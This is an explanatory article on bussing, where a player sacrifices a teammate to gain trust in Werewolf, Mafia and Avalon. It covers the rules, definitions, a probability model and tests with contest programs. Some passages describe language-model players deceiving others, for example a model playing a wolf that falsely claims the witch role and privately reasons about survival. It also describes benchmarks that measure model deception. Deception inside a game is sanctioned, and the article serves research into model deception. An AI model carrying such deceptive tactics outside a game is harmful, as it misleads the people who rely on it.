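# Bussing: Sacrificing Teammates to Gain Trust in Hidden-Role Games, and Whether Language Models Do It

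## The games and the players

Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon are party games in which a small secret team tries to pass for loyal members of a larger group. The traitors know one another, while the other players know only that there are traitors and have to find them by talking, voting and watching how everyone else votes. A traitor sometimes acts against their own team to win trust. For example, a werewolf may help vote out a fellow werewolf, which players call bussing, or an Avalon spy may let a mission succeed that they could have sabotaged. People have played these games face to face since the 1980s. In the past few years, researchers have also had language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play them against one another, and have recorded every speech and vote.

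### Mafia and Werewolf

Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia in 1986 at Moscow State University, where he was studying psychology and teaching a class of high-school students. In *A Mind Game*, Andrew Plotkin (2010) reprints Davidoff's account of the invention. Davidoff had been sending a couple of students into the hall to agree on a topic, which the class then had to guess, and while watching he realised that "WHO is in agreement is the biggest secret of all". Plotkin came across the game in 1997 and changed the gangsters to werewolves. Mafia and Werewolf are now two names for the same game, and "wolf" here means the secret player in either version.

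Under Plotkin's rules, every player draws a card with a secret role. Two players are wolves and the rest are villagers. A moderator runs the game without taking a side. At night everyone closes their eyes, then the wolves open theirs, recognise each other and silently agree on someone to kill. In the morning the moderator announces the death, and the survivors argue about who did it. They may say anything they like, true or false. As soon as a majority votes for one player, that player dies. Dead players may not speak for the rest of the game. The cycle then repeats.

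The villagers win by eliminating every wolf. The wolves win at parity, when there are as many wolves as other living players. With two wolves and two villagers left, the villagers can no longer form a majority without a wolf's vote, and the next night kill would give the wolves a majority. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, describe the same ending for AIWolfDial, an international contest for Werewolf-playing programs. Migdal (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, lets play continue until only one side is alive, and says that ending at parity instead would change his results only slightly in form.

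Parity comes sooner than most newcomers expect. Suppose seven people play, two of them wolves, the game opens at night, nobody blocks a kill and every vote removes somebody. By the first vote, two wolves face four villagers. If the village votes out a villager, the next night kill leaves two wolves against two villagers, and the game is over. If it votes out a wolf, the night kill leaves one wolf against three villagers, and a wrong second vote followed by another kill brings parity. The villagers therefore need two correct votes in a row, and a wolf who helps vote out their partner gives them the first.

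Votes in the usual game are public, and experienced players remember them. Plotkin warns that never voting to kill a particular player looks bad for both people, unless the voter has inside knowledge that the other is innocent. So wolves who always spare each other give other players evidence that they are teammates. Plotkin's version requires a majority to remove someone, while Migdal's removes whoever has the most votes and breaks ties at random.

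The games also differ in how much the wolves can plan together. In the nine-player AIWolfDial game, the two wolves may "whisper" to each other at night. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), one wolf proposes a victim and the other makes the final choice. The wolves in *Even More Deception* (2026) cannot communicate, so one wolf picks the victim alone. Partners with a private channel could in principle agree to sacrifice one of them. Without that channel, a wolf who votes against a partner is acting alone, and the partner has to work out why from the public discussion.

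### Special roles and the role reveal

Most versions give a few villagers special powers. The most common of these roles is the seer, who picks one player each night and privately learns whether that player is a wolf or, in some versions, the player's exact role. A seer who shares what they learned can get a wolf voted out the next day, but also becomes the obvious target for the next night kill. A wolf can also claim to be the seer and invent results.

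Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) showed how much the seer can matter with a simulation in *Werewolf Arena*, a framework in which language models play the game against each other. They simulated 100,000 eight-player games with two wolves and no discussion, and the villagers won 1.2 per cent of them. When they added a seer who announced every wolf found and whom all the villagers always believed, the villagers won every game. Real play falls somewhere in between, because nobody has to believe the seer.

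When the village votes someone out, the medium learns which team that player belonged to. Other games include a guard, doctor or bodyguard, who protects one player each night. AIWolfDial adds the possessed, a human without powers who wins with the wolves. Foaster's benchmark for comparing language models has six players: two wolves, a seer, two ordinary villagers and a witch, who has one potion to save the wolves' victim and another to kill a player. The players also publicly elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Foaster added the election because players otherwise have almost nothing to reason from at the start of the game.

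Under Plotkin's rules, anyone who dies turns over their card, so a medium would be pointless. The rule that everyone sees an eliminated player's true role is called the role reveal. Foaster applies it to players who lose the daytime vote, and Migdal makes the victim's faction public. The rule is optional, and Davidoff's original game did not use it. The villagers there could remove any number of people in a day and found out whether they had succeeded only by ending the day and seeing if any killers were left. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, the loser of the vote also leaves without disclosing a role.

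A wolf has much more to gain from voting against a partner when the game reveals dead players' roles, because the whole table sees that a wolf has died and can check who voted for it. Without a reveal, the village may never learn that it voted out a wolf, and nobody can point to the vote as proof of good faith. If the game has a medium, that player learns the dead player's role but still has to persuade the others.

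### Avalon

Avalon is a King Arthur version of Don Eskridge's game The Resistance, and no player is eliminated during the game. A majority loyal to Arthur tries to complete missions, while a minority of spies, who know each other, tries to sabotage them. Most of the language model experiments in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) use the five-player game, which has three loyal players and two spies. One of the loyal players is Merlin, who knows who the spies are, and one of the spies is the Assassin.

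There are at most five missions, for teams of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players. For each mission, the leader proposes a team, and all the players discuss it and vote openly to approve or reject it. If they reject it, the player to the leader's left becomes leader and proposes another. Under the printed rules of The Resistance, the spies win after five rejections in a row; in Ellawela's version, the fifth proposal goes through automatically.

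Each member of the approved team then secretly plays a card face down. Loyal players must play "success", while a spy may play either "success" or "fail". Someone shuffles the cards before turning them over, so the players learn how many fail cards there were but not who played them. One fail card fails the mission, except on the fourth mission in games of seven or more players, which takes two. Three successful missions put the loyal players ahead, and three failed missions win the game outright for the spies.

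After the loyal side gets three successes, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for the spies. Until then, the Assassin is an ordinary evil character with no special power, according to Dized's rules guide to *The Resistance: Avalon*. Because of this guess, Merlin has to steer the loyal players without being obvious about it. Merlin is also the only player a spy cannot fool by behaving well.

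In Werewolf, a player who votes against a teammate does so publicly and can remove that teammate for good, which also loses their side a vote and a voice in the discussion. In Avalon, mission cards are played secretly and remove nobody. A spy who plays "success" gives up a chance to sink one mission but still has a partner, and both are free to sabotage the next. The spy also gets less credit than a Werewolf voter, because the others see only that the mission had no fail card, and every member of the team shares the credit. Playing "success" does help the spy avoid exposure, since on a two-person team a loyal member who sees a fail card knows who played it.

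### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can't play a game or remember earlier rounds on its own, so researchers write a program around it. Bailis and colleagues call their program the Game Master. It deals out the roles, enforces the rules, prompts each player for its moves and adds each event to the players' records. The model together with its record and instructions is usually called an agent. Five agents can run on the same model, as in Ellawela's games, where OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every role. Foaster instead had seven models play each other in pairs, with ten matches per pair.

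Before each move, the program sends the model a prompt containing the rules or a summary of them, the player's secret role and any information that role gives the player. The templates in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) are typical. A wolf's prompt gives the number of players, the number in each role and the name of the wolf's partner. Before a speech, the model must pick a role to pretend to have and a living player to cast suspicion on. At the vote, it must pick a target.

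The prompts in Ellawela's games contain more than rules. An ordinary spy receives the order "Sabotage missions and deceive the good players!" and, before each speech, a reminder to appear trustworthy. A spy on a mission must answer "success" or "fail", with an instruction to choose strategically. Since these instructions make lying unsurprising, how a model lies is more interesting than whether it does.

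Along with its role, the model receives a record of the game so far, which in Avalon means past missions, votes and discussion. Bailis and colleagues keep two kinds of memory for each player: a log of events, including private ones such as the seer's findings, and short summaries that the model writes of each day's debate. They also shuffle the names whenever a player has to choose someone, because earlier work had found models picking the first or last name on the list. In some of his games, Ellawela let memories carry over from one game to the next so that players could acquire reputations.

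Before acting, the model often writes private reasoning that the experimenter can see but the other players cannot. In one of Foaster's games, Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was playing a wolf named Hugo and let slip that the wolves had targeted Alice in the night, which only the wolves and the witch could have known. When pressed to explain, Hugo confidently claimed to be the witch and said he had saved her. In its private reasoning, the model wrote, "This is my only play to survive." The real witch eventually used the death potion to counter the lie. Researchers want such private text because it is good evidence of a plan, though it may not fully explain why a model acted as it did.

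Tanaka and colleagues make the private stage more elaborate. Their agent drafts one quick thought and three considered ones each time somebody speaks or the conversation stalls. The model then scores each thought from 1 to 5 on how much it is worth saying now, with a lower score if it risks revealing a secret. When no specific player is expected to speak, the agent normally speaks only if its best considered thought scores at least 4. It saves its last remark of the day for announcing its vote. Other systems are simpler. Players in *Werewolf Arena* bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn to speak, and Ellawela's players speak in a fixed order, a sentence or two at a time.

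After talking, the players make their moves by giving a name or a card in a format that the program can read. Some experimenters also ask the players what they think of each other. In the seven-player game in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), every player rates every other living player's reliability from 1 to 10 at the end of each day. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), models instead read transcripts of finished Werewolf games, as seen by one non-wolf player, and answered sixteen different questions about whether a certain other player was the wolf. For the most capable models, a single number representing the degree of belief predicted the answers well, so it makes sense to speak of a model's suspicion of another player going up or down.

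The transcripts came from Game Arena, a public platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle where AI models compete at games. The platform added Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind uses the game to test whether a model can detect manipulation and how well it can deceive, without real-world stakes. Werewolf is also convenient for studying betrayal because the experimenter knows every player's role from the start, and can tell a villager's honest vote against a wolf from a vote by the wolf's own partner.

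Players in hidden-role games sometimes harm their own side to gain trust. A wolf's vote against its partner can eliminate half of a two-wolf team, and a spy's success card gives the loyal side a third of the missions it needs.

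## What counts as sacrificing a teammate

Bussing is when a wolf helps vote out a fellow wolf to look loyal to the village. The name comes from the phrase "to throw under the bus". MafiaScum Wiki's *Bussing*, an entry by people who play Mafia on a message board, calls the attacking wolf the "busser" and the partner the "bussee". The busser keeps a distance from the partner "to the extent of causing their elimination", and ideally does much of the persuading. When the dead player turns out to be a wolf, many of the others doubt that a wolf would try so hard to get a partner killed, and decide that the busser must be a villager.

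Experienced players know about bussing, so they may suspect that a player who turned on a teammate did it to gain their trust. They call this kind of circular guessing WIFOM, or "wine in front of me", after a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to deduce which of two cups holds poison from what his opponent would expect him to believe. Bussing is nearly as old as Mafia itself, and according to MafiaScum Wiki that is the main reason its effectiveness varies.

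### What players mean by the word

Epicmafia Wiki, written by players on another site, defines bussing in much the same way, as a wolf turning on a fellow wolf to win the villagers' trust, usually by supporting the vote against them and sometimes by leading it. It also advises wolves to attack a partner the way they would attack anyone if they were a villager, so someone who normally votes more or less at random should bus that way too. A player who is usually bad at finding wolves will attract suspicion if they suddenly seem to know where the wolves are. The partner has to act as well, because a partner who takes the accusation too calmly looks like a willing victim.

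The SC2Mafia Wiki glossary defines bussing differently, as accusing or voting for a teammate without seriously trying to get them eliminated. If one of the two later dies, the survivor can benefit by reminding the village of their old quarrel. Other players call this distancing. The distinction matters when counting sacrifices, because a wolf who criticises a partner and then votes for somebody else has usually given up nothing. Here, "distancing" means accusing or voting for a teammate without seriously trying to eliminate them, and "bussing" means getting them eliminated.

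Whether an accusation is distancing or bussing depends on what the wolf is trying to do, so the difference can be hard to see from outside. A wolf may accuse a partner for show and then watch the village act on the accusation. This is distancing gone wrong, but to everyone else at the table it looks the same as a successful bus.

Japanese players call the tactic *miuchi-giri* (身内切り), roughly "cutting off one's own". In a bachelor's thesis on computer Werewolf, *人狼ゲームにおける人狼の役職推定を用いた身内切りの検討*, Akamine (赤嶺, 2021) studied a version in which a wolf poses as the seer and announces that a partner is a wolf. Chinese players have the phrase *da daogou* (打倒勾), "playing the reverse hook", which seems to mean siding with the real seer against a wolf partner who is posing as the seer. Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, mentions it without a definition, as an option for a wolf whom the false seer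 has just declared innocent.

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) gives a short list of experienced human players' conventional tactics, which includes accusing a fellow wolf to gain trust and posing as the seer.

The closest equivalent in Avalon is the early pass, in which a spy on a mission team plays "success" in an early mission, usually so that the other players will trust them with a later one.

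### Three conditions

Bussing and early passes are both sacrifices, in the sense of a knowing cost to one's own side, accepted for credibility. An act has to meet three conditions to count:

- **Knowledge.** The actor knows that the target is a teammate or, for an early pass, that the card helps the other side.
- **Cost.** The act would lower the team's chances of winning if it changed nobody's beliefs.
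- **Purpose.** The actor does it so that the others will later believe them, or believe a teammate.

A move counts as a sacrifice only if it would hurt the player's own team even if it earned no trust. To test this, suppose the villagers forgot every speech and vote as soon as the day ended. A wolf who had voted out a partner would still have one partner fewer, so the vote meets the condition. A wolf who had only called the partner "a bit quiet" would be no worse off. A spy's success card also meets the condition, because it brings the loyal players one mission closer to winning whatever they think of the spy.

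The definition also excludes some success cards. If two spies are on a mission that a single fail card can defeat, one of them can play "success" and leave the sabotage to the other. Their side still wins the mission, and the other players see one fail card instead of two. This is good coordination, but the spies give up nothing as long as the partner does play "fail".

Some language-model games include a similar idea in their prompts. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) forbids the wolf from voting out a teammate "unless absolutely necessary to maintain cover", which treats the vote as a loss justified only by the need to stay credible.

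### Votes against a doomed partner

In a game with two wolves and four villagers alive, four votes make a majority. If all four villagers have already voted for one of the wolves, the other wolf's vote doesn't change the outcome. Casting it may make that wolf look good the next day, but it is distancing, because the partner was going to die anyway. If only three villagers have voted for the partner, the same vote kills the partner, and a wolf who knowingly casts it for the sake of their own reputation is bussing.

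A wolf often has to vote before knowing how the others will. The expected harm to the team is the chance that the vote decides the result, multiplied by how much the partner's death would hurt the team. Sacrifice is therefore a matter of degree, and a wolf sacrifices very little by voting against a partner who is almost certain to be eliminated anyway. Language-model wolves cast such votes too, so simply counting votes against partners can make them look more willing to sacrifice partners than they are.

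Observers also read too much into these votes. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was given the record of a Mafia game between language models and tried to identify the two mafia members. It described one player, River, joining the final vote against another, Ronny, as "strategic distancing", something mafia members do once a teammate is likely to be voted out. Its prediction was wrong. The same explanation would fit almost anyone who joins a popular vote late, including a villager who has finally made up their mind.

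Leading the vote against a partner is a much clearer case of sacrifice. A wolf who makes the first serious accusation against an unsuspected partner, and keeps arguing until the village agrees, may bring in several votes besides their own, and the partner could well have survived without those votes. This can be a real sacrifice even if the final count is so lopsided that the wolf's own vote made no difference, because the wolf's speeches won the other votes. The reward is larger too. In the SC2Mafia glossary, leading a vote that removes a mafia member is among the most common reasons for treating a player as "cleared", which means the village considers their loyalty settled.

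### The false seer

A wolf can also sacrifice a partner by inventing evidence against them. Goto tested this in 2019 with programs from a Werewolf contest, in the experiment that prompted Akamine's work. A wolf claimed to be the seer and declared a fellow wolf guilty on the first day, whatever the state of the game. Goto expected the village to vote the partner out. The medium, an honest villager, would then confirm that the partner had been a wolf, which would support the false seer's accusation.

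This meets all three conditions, and the harm to the wolves is clear because the partner may not have been under any suspicion on the first day. The plan sharply lowered the wolves' win rate in Goto's games. Akamine therefore had the false seer denounce a partner only when a program that estimates roles from behaviour rated that partner at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 of how wolf-like they seemed. This makes the accusation look more natural. It should also hurt the wolves less, since a partner who behaves that much like a wolf may soon be eliminated anyway.

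In a Chinese version of the plan, the accused partner helps. Many Chinese games allow a wolf to "self-explode" (自爆), or openly admit to being a wolf and leave the game. Moegirlpedia advises that a false seer may accuse a teammate of being a wolf, who then self-explodes to make the seer's claim look true. The wolves don't have to win a vote, and the village doesn't need a medium to confirm the accusation.

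### Spies who do not know their teammates

Some versions of Avalon include Oberon, an evil character who does not know who the other spies are and is unknown to them. If Oberon accuses another spy or argues for keeping one off a mission, any resemblance to bussing is accidental, because Oberon does not know that the target is a teammate. The same is true when an ordinary spy accuses Oberon.

Oberon can still make an early pass. To play "success" on purpose, a spy only needs to know which side they are on. Oberon knows this, and also knows that the card will help the loyal players.

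### Wolves who give themselves up

Self-sacrifice means deliberately getting oneself eliminated to help one's side, and it is mostly a villagers' tactic. In *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, Ito and Grimbergen (2017) studied the records of 50 games between people and found players drawing the vote onto themselves in 29 of them. In 22 games a player said the village could safely execute them, and in seven a player asked to be executed. These players were mainly ordinary villagers on the first day, trying to keep the village from killing its seer or medium by mistake. Ito and Grimbergen found the tactic in only 170 of 100,000 games played by contest programs.

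A wolf would normally avoid making this offer because losing a wolf badly hurts the team, but Ito and Grimbergen suggest two reasons to make it. The offer can make the wolf look like a villager, or it can support a partner who is pretending to have a special role. A wolf who only wants to look like a villager does best if the village declines, because the wolf then gets credit for a selfless offer and stays alive. If the village accepts, the wolf is eliminated and only a partner can benefit, so the condition about purpose includes making others believe a teammate.

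Wolves also remove themselves for reasons unrelated to trust. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 hours of televised Chinese Werewolf played by skilled players. In one game, a wolf with two living partners had a special role that would allow two kills a night once the other wolves were gone. The wolf hinted in public that one partner should reveal himself at once, which would end the day's debate and start the next night. The other partner would make a kill that night and reveal himself the following day, leaving the special wolf to make two more.

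The partners were to give up their places in the game for three quick kills. This would be a sacrifice in the everyday sense, but not the kind that includes bussing, because it wasn't meant to make anyone more trusted. A teammate who self-explodes to back up a false seer does make that kind of sacrifice, even though the confession is the same in both games.

### Whose victory the vote serves

Bussing is a team tactic, even though it looks treacherous, because under the usual rules a bussed wolf who is eliminated still wins if the wolves win.

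A wolf who votes out a partner to stay alive is harder to classify. Suppose the two wolves are tied for the most votes and one breaks the tie against the other. The team was going to lose a wolf either way, so the vote only decides which one it keeps. Keeping the wolf the village trusts more may be best for both of them. But if the village would just as readily have voted out a villager, and the wolf turned on the partner because that felt safer, the wolf has lowered the team's chances of winning in order to survive.

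This kind of selfish betrayal makes the most sense when a player has their own goal. Some Mafia games include third parties besides the two main sides, and SockMafia's *How to play Mafia* explains that they may win just by surviving to the end, whichever side wins. A player with that goal has no reason to care what happens to an ally who is no longer useful. The jester in *Triadic Werewolf* wins alone if the village votes the jester out, so a jester who invites votes looks like a self-sacrificing villager while actually trying to win.

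A player can also want their own side to lose. *Even More Deception* includes "malevolent" players with this aim. One malevolent wolf wrote in its private reasoning that it needed "a facade of a helpful villager to gain trust". It planned to steer the vote towards another player, apparently its partner, and then try to get itself voted out. The first step would look like ordinary bussing, and only the second, which eliminates the last wolf and makes the villagers win, would reveal the player's aim.

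Players sometimes feign selfishness to hide that they are teammates. In a "double bus", two wolves close to elimination attack each other as if each were only trying to survive. MafiaScum Wiki notes that other players may mistake this for a quarrel between two villagers and stop taking it seriously.

### Villagers who look like bussers

Once a group knows about bussing, a wolf can use that knowledge against an honest accuser. Epicmafia players call this reverse anti-bussing, or "Wargazming". An ordinary villager, whom the others have not yet cleared, makes a strong case against a real wolf. Instead of just denying it, the wolf leads the cleared villagers to believe that the accuser is a fellow wolf who is bussing. If this works, the village may vote out the wolf and then go after the accuser.

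The supposed busser is a villager, so no wolf has sacrificed a teammate here. The trick is the opposite of what MafiaScum players call a reverse bus, in which a wolf who is about to be eliminated attacks a real partner and hopes the village will then treat that partner as a proven villager. In both cases, the village has a dead wolf and a survivor who argued with that wolf, and it must decide how much weight to give the argument when judging the survivor.

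| Act | Cost to the actor's side | Intended gain | What the others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Little or none, unless the village acts on it | The two do not look like partners | An accusation or a vote |
| Bussing | A wolf, with their vote and voice | The busser looks like a villager | Speeches and votes, plus the dead player's role if there is a role reveal |
| False seer names a fellow wolf | A wolf | The seer claim looks true | The claim, then whatever confirms it |
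| Early pass | A chance to sink a mission | A place on a later mission | A mission without a fail card |
| Self-sacrifice by a wolf | The wolf's own place in the game | A partner becomes more believable | A request for votes or an open confession |
| Selfish betrayal | A wolf | The betrayer's own goal | The same speeches and votes as in bussing |
| Reverse anti-bussing | None | An honest accuser looks like a wolf | A player claiming that their accuser is bussing them |

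## When losing a wolf helps the wolves

A wolf who busses gives up a partner in the hope of gaining trust. Judging that trade is easier if we know how much a partner is worth when the village votes at random, so trust has no effect.

### What a partner is worth

In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, Migdal leaves out the special roles and ignores the debate. Each day the village eliminates a living player at random, and each night the wolves kill a villager, so every round removes two players. Let w(n, m) be the wolves' chance of winning when n players are about to vote and m of them are wolves. The vote hits a wolf with probability m/n and a villager with probability (n − m)/n, which gives a recurrence, an equation that works out each value from those of smaller games:

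w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1)

The value is 0 when no wolves are left and 1 when the wolves reach parity. The calculations here use Migdal's recurrence with this parity rule, as does *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026), a mathematical study of the television game *The Traitors*.

With three players and one wolf, the wolf survives the vote two times in three and then wins with the next night kill, so w(3, 1) is 2/3. With five players and one wolf, the wolf has to survive two votes, which happens with probability 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53 per cent. With five players and two wolves, the vote removes a villager three times in five, and the wolves win that night. Otherwise, the vote removes a wolf, which leaves one wolf among three players after the night kill. The wolves' chance of winning is therefore 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15, or about 87 per cent.

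Suppose seven players, two of them wolves, are about to vote. If they vote out a villager, the night kill leaves five players, two of them wolves, and the wolves win 87 per cent of the time. If they vote out a wolf, the night kill leaves five players, one of them a wolf, and the wolf wins 53 per cent of the time. Losing a partner therefore lowers the wolves' chance of winning by 33 percentage points, and a betrayal helps them only if it changes later votes enough to make up for that loss.

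How much the wolves lose when a teammate is voted out depends on the game. In a 15-player game with three wolves, the recurrence puts their chance of winning at 79 per cent after the village votes out a villager and 61 per cent after it votes out a wolf, a difference of about 19 points. A team of three can spare a member more easily than a team of two. If a seven-player game opens with a night kill, only six people take part in the first vote. With two wolves among them, the wolves win that night if the village votes out a villager. If it votes out a wolf, the remaining wolf has a 75 per cent chance of winning.

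Under random voting, replacing a villager with a wolf never hurts the wolves. Migdal proves this by imagining an extra player who could be on either side and whom the wolves would kill last. For most of the game, this player's side makes no difference to who dies. It also doesn't matter if the village votes them out. If they are still alive when all the other wolves are dead, the village has won if they are a villager, but the game continues if they are a wolf, which can only help the wolves.

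### A village that ignores votes

Random voting is the best strategy the village has when there is no seer. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) showed how a village can carry it out even with wolves taking part. All the players announce a number at the same moment. They add up the numbers, divide by the number of living players, and use the remainder to pick who dies. As long as one villager chooses a number at random, the wolves can't steer the result. The villagers then all vote for the chosen player, who always dies because the villagers are the majority.

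No other plan can do better, because the wolves could follow it too, acting exactly as villagers would. Braverman and colleagues point out that the wolves' daytime actions make no difference while the villagers are in the majority. If the number picks a wolf, that wolf's partner votes for it along with everyone else and gains no trust by doing so. A speech against it wouldn't help either. Bussing can help the wolves only if the villagers draw conclusions from what people say and how they vote, as they do in almost every real game.

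Wolves can also get rid of one of their own by killing a partner at night. In *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, Wang (2024) proves that in a game without a seer, where the village votes at random, this is always worse for the wolves than killing a villager. They lose a teammate and spare an opponent, and the kill doesn't affect the village's random vote.

Wang also finds that wolves should sometimes refuse to give up a partner, even if this exposes the whole team. In his version the game continues until one side is dead. Suppose two wolves and two villagers are left, and the random number picks a wolf. If both wolves vote for a villager, they force a tie, and chance decides who dies. This raises their chance of winning from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The vote reveals both wolves to the villagers, but staying hidden would no longer help the wolves much.

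Knight found a case in which wolves benefit from losing a teammate without gaining any trust. In his proposed system for *The Traitors*, the loyal players agree on a fixed order and everyone votes for the person after them, so each player gets one vote and chance decides who leaves. Anyone who breaks the order stands out immediately, and the group votes that player out the next day. But a traitor can break it to give a loyal player a second vote, which guarantees that the loyal player leaves.

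The traitors thus give up one of their own tomorrow in exchange for a guaranteed hit today. Knight checked every game of up to 25 players and five traitors in the phase where the fixed order applies. The trade helped the traitors as a team in eight situations, all close to the end of that phase. The largest gain was 1.9 points, with 11 players and four traitors, where the traitors win about 98 per cent of the time anyway. So losing a traitor can help the team slightly even without any gain in trust, but only against a village that votes by a rigid rule.

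### The break-even rule

Against villagers who do respond to votes, the question is how much trust a wolf needs to gain. Suppose one of two wolves is deciding whether to turn on the other before a vote. Let d be the chance that the village eliminates the partner without the betrayal, and e the chance that it does so with the betrayal. Three more numbers describe the wolves' chance of winning afterwards:

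- A is their chance with both wolves alive.
- B is their chance with one wolf left, whom the others trust no more than before.
- C is their chance with one wolf left, whom the others trust because of the betrayal.

If the wolf stays out of it, the team's chance of winning is dB + (1 − d)A. If the wolf busses, the chance is eC + (1 − e)A. The second is larger when

e(A − C) < d(A − B)

The left side is the team's expected loss from bussing, and the right side is its expected loss from leaving the partner to the village. Solving for C shows that C must exceed A − (d/e)(A − B) for bussing to be worthwhile.

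In the game with seven voters, A is 87 per cent and B is 53 per cent. If the partner is doomed, d and e are both 1, so voting against the partner helps whenever C is higher than B. The team was going to lose that wolf anyway, so any gain in trust is an advantage. Voting against a doomed partner is only distancing, but much the same arithmetic applies when the partner is very likely to be voted out.

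If the betrayal instead raises the partner's chance of elimination from 0.5 to 0.8, C must exceed about 66 per cent. If nobody suspects the partner, d is 0, and C must exceed the 87 per cent that the two wolves had together.

To win, the last wolf has to survive two votes. Five players are left after the night kill, so an untrusted wolf has a one-in-five chance of being voted out at the first vote and a one-in-three chance at the second. If trust multiplies both risks by the same number r, the wolf wins with probability (1 − r/5)(1 − r/3). For this to reach 87 per cent, r must fall to about 0.26, which means the village would vote the wolf out about 5 per cent of the time at the first vote and 9 per cent at the second. For the partner in moderate danger, r only has to fall to about 0.7.

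| Players voting | Partner's position | d | e | C must exceed | Survivor's risk, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Doomed | 1 | 1 | 53% | Anything below 100% |
| Seven | In danger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 66% | Below about 70% |
| Seven | Safe | 0 | 1 | 87% | Below about 26% |
| Six | Doomed | 1 | 1 | 75% | Anything below 100% |
| Six | In danger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 84% | Below about 63% |
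| Six | Safe | 0 | 1 | 100% | Impossible |

The values of d and e are illustrative, not measured from real games, but they show that bussing a safe partner risks more than it can gain. With seven voters, a wolf who brings down an unsuspected partner and becomes completely trusted raises the team's chance of winning from 87 to 100 per cent, a gain of 13 points. If the wolf earns no trust, the team's chance falls by 33 points. Bussing a doomed partner can add up to 47 points and at worst changes nothing.

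With six voters, betraying a safe partner can't help the wolves, because they win if the village votes out any villager. They should try to make that happen instead of sacrificing a partner so that one wolf looks honest.

### What the rule leaves out

In the examples, B comes from random voting, so a wolf who stays loyal to a partner the village later votes out is no more suspicious than anyone else. This may overestimate B, because after a role reveal people look at who defended the dead wolf. If having defended the partner makes the survivor twice as likely to be voted out as under random voting, the survivor's chance of winning falls from 53 per cent to 20 per cent. For the partner in moderate danger, C then only has to exceed 45 per cent, so bussing would help the wolf even if it earned no trust and only avoided the suspicion. Many betrayals may be defensive in this way.

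But the random model leaves out other ways a wolf could use its vote. When villagers each vote at random, their votes scatter, so two wolves who vote for the same villager will often decide the result. Knight calculates that this raises the wolves' chance of winning from 77 per cent to 90 per cent in the game with seven players and two wolves. A wolf who votes for a partner gives up this advantage for the day and also risks losing the partner.

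A seer can reduce both what the wolves lose by bussing and what they gain from it. If a trusted seer has just announced that the partner is a wolf, d is close to 1 and the other wolf has little to lose by joining in. But the seer may check the survivor the following night, and no reputation will protect that wolf if the other players believe the seer's report. Braverman and colleagues found that without a detective, their name for the seer, a wolf team about the size of the square root of the number of players has a fair chance of winning, but with even one detective, the wolves need to be a fixed share of all the players to have a comparable chance, however large the game.

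The rule also gives the wolves the same chance A whether they attempt no betrayal or attempt one and the partner survives. In practice, the village might vote out the accuser instead, leaving only the wolf who was just accused. A failed accusation could also help the wolves, since two players who have quarrelled in public look less like partners.

C depends on the players and the rules. It may be barely higher than B in a game without a role reveal or a medium, or in a group that has seen bussing before. How much players should trust the survivor is a separate question, because a wolf benefits from their trust whether or not it is reasonable.

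Finally, the rule counts a team's win as a win for the wolf it sacrificed. In *The Traitors*, only players who remain at the end share the prize, so a banished traitor gets nothing from a partner's victory. Knight therefore analyses the game mainly as a contest between individuals. A traitor trying to win the money might turn on a partner when, by the rule, they shouldn't, and no traitor would willingly be banished.

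### Tests with programmed agents

Before language models could play Werewolf, students in Japan tested bussing with programs written for the AIWolf contests. These programs followed hand-coded strategies and spoke in fixed sentence patterns, such as "I think this player is a wolf". The usual contest game had 15 players: three wolves, a seer, a medium, a guard, a possessed and eight ordinary villagers.

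Goto ran the first of these tests in 2019 for a graduation thesis at Oita National College of Technology, using programs that had reached the final of a 2017 contest. In these games, described earlier, a false seer always denounced a partner on the first day. The wolves' win rate fell by "about 40%", according to Akamine, who does not say whether that means percentage points or a share of the original rate.

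The 40 per cent fall is more likely to be a share of the wolves' original win rate than a fall of 40 percentage points. To fall 40 points, the wolves would have had to start above 40 per cent, and wolves in these contests usually did worse than that. They won 35.5 per cent of Akamine's games without bussing and about 21 per cent of the games in Ito and Grimbergen's baseline. In the 2022 contest final, no program won more than 30 per cent of its games on the wolves' side, according to Yoshino's (吉野, 2023) student poster *人狼知能における人狼陣営の勝率を上げる人狼陣営の場面ごとの行動の分析*. If Goto's wolves started at 35 per cent, a fall of 40 per cent would have taken them to 21 per cent.

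Akamine thought the problem might be timing, and compared several ways of choosing the day. In some games the false seer denounced a partner on a fixed day, from the first to the fifth, and in others on a random day. In the version Akamine proposed, the false seer waited until a partner's score for wolf-like behaviour reached 0.8. The score came from the role-guessing method of takeda, a program that had won an earlier international contest. Each condition had 3,000 games.

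Waiting for suspicion worked better than the other methods on each of the five days. The break-even rule predicts this, because a partner who already looks like a wolf has a high d and the wolves lose little by giving them up. Even so, the wolves won only 27.17 per cent of games with this method, against 35.50 per cent when takeda's wolves never bussed. That difference of 8.33 points is nearly a quarter of their wins, and it is too large to be due to chance with so many games.

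Akamine was fairly pleased with the result, because the aim was to give programs a wider range of tactics so that people would enjoy playing against them, and the loss was much smaller than Goto's. The tactic still failed as a way of winning, and it may have done more harm than the result suggests. A wolf betrayed a partner only when that partner reached the threshold, so some games may have had no betrayal, and including those games would make bussing look less harmful.

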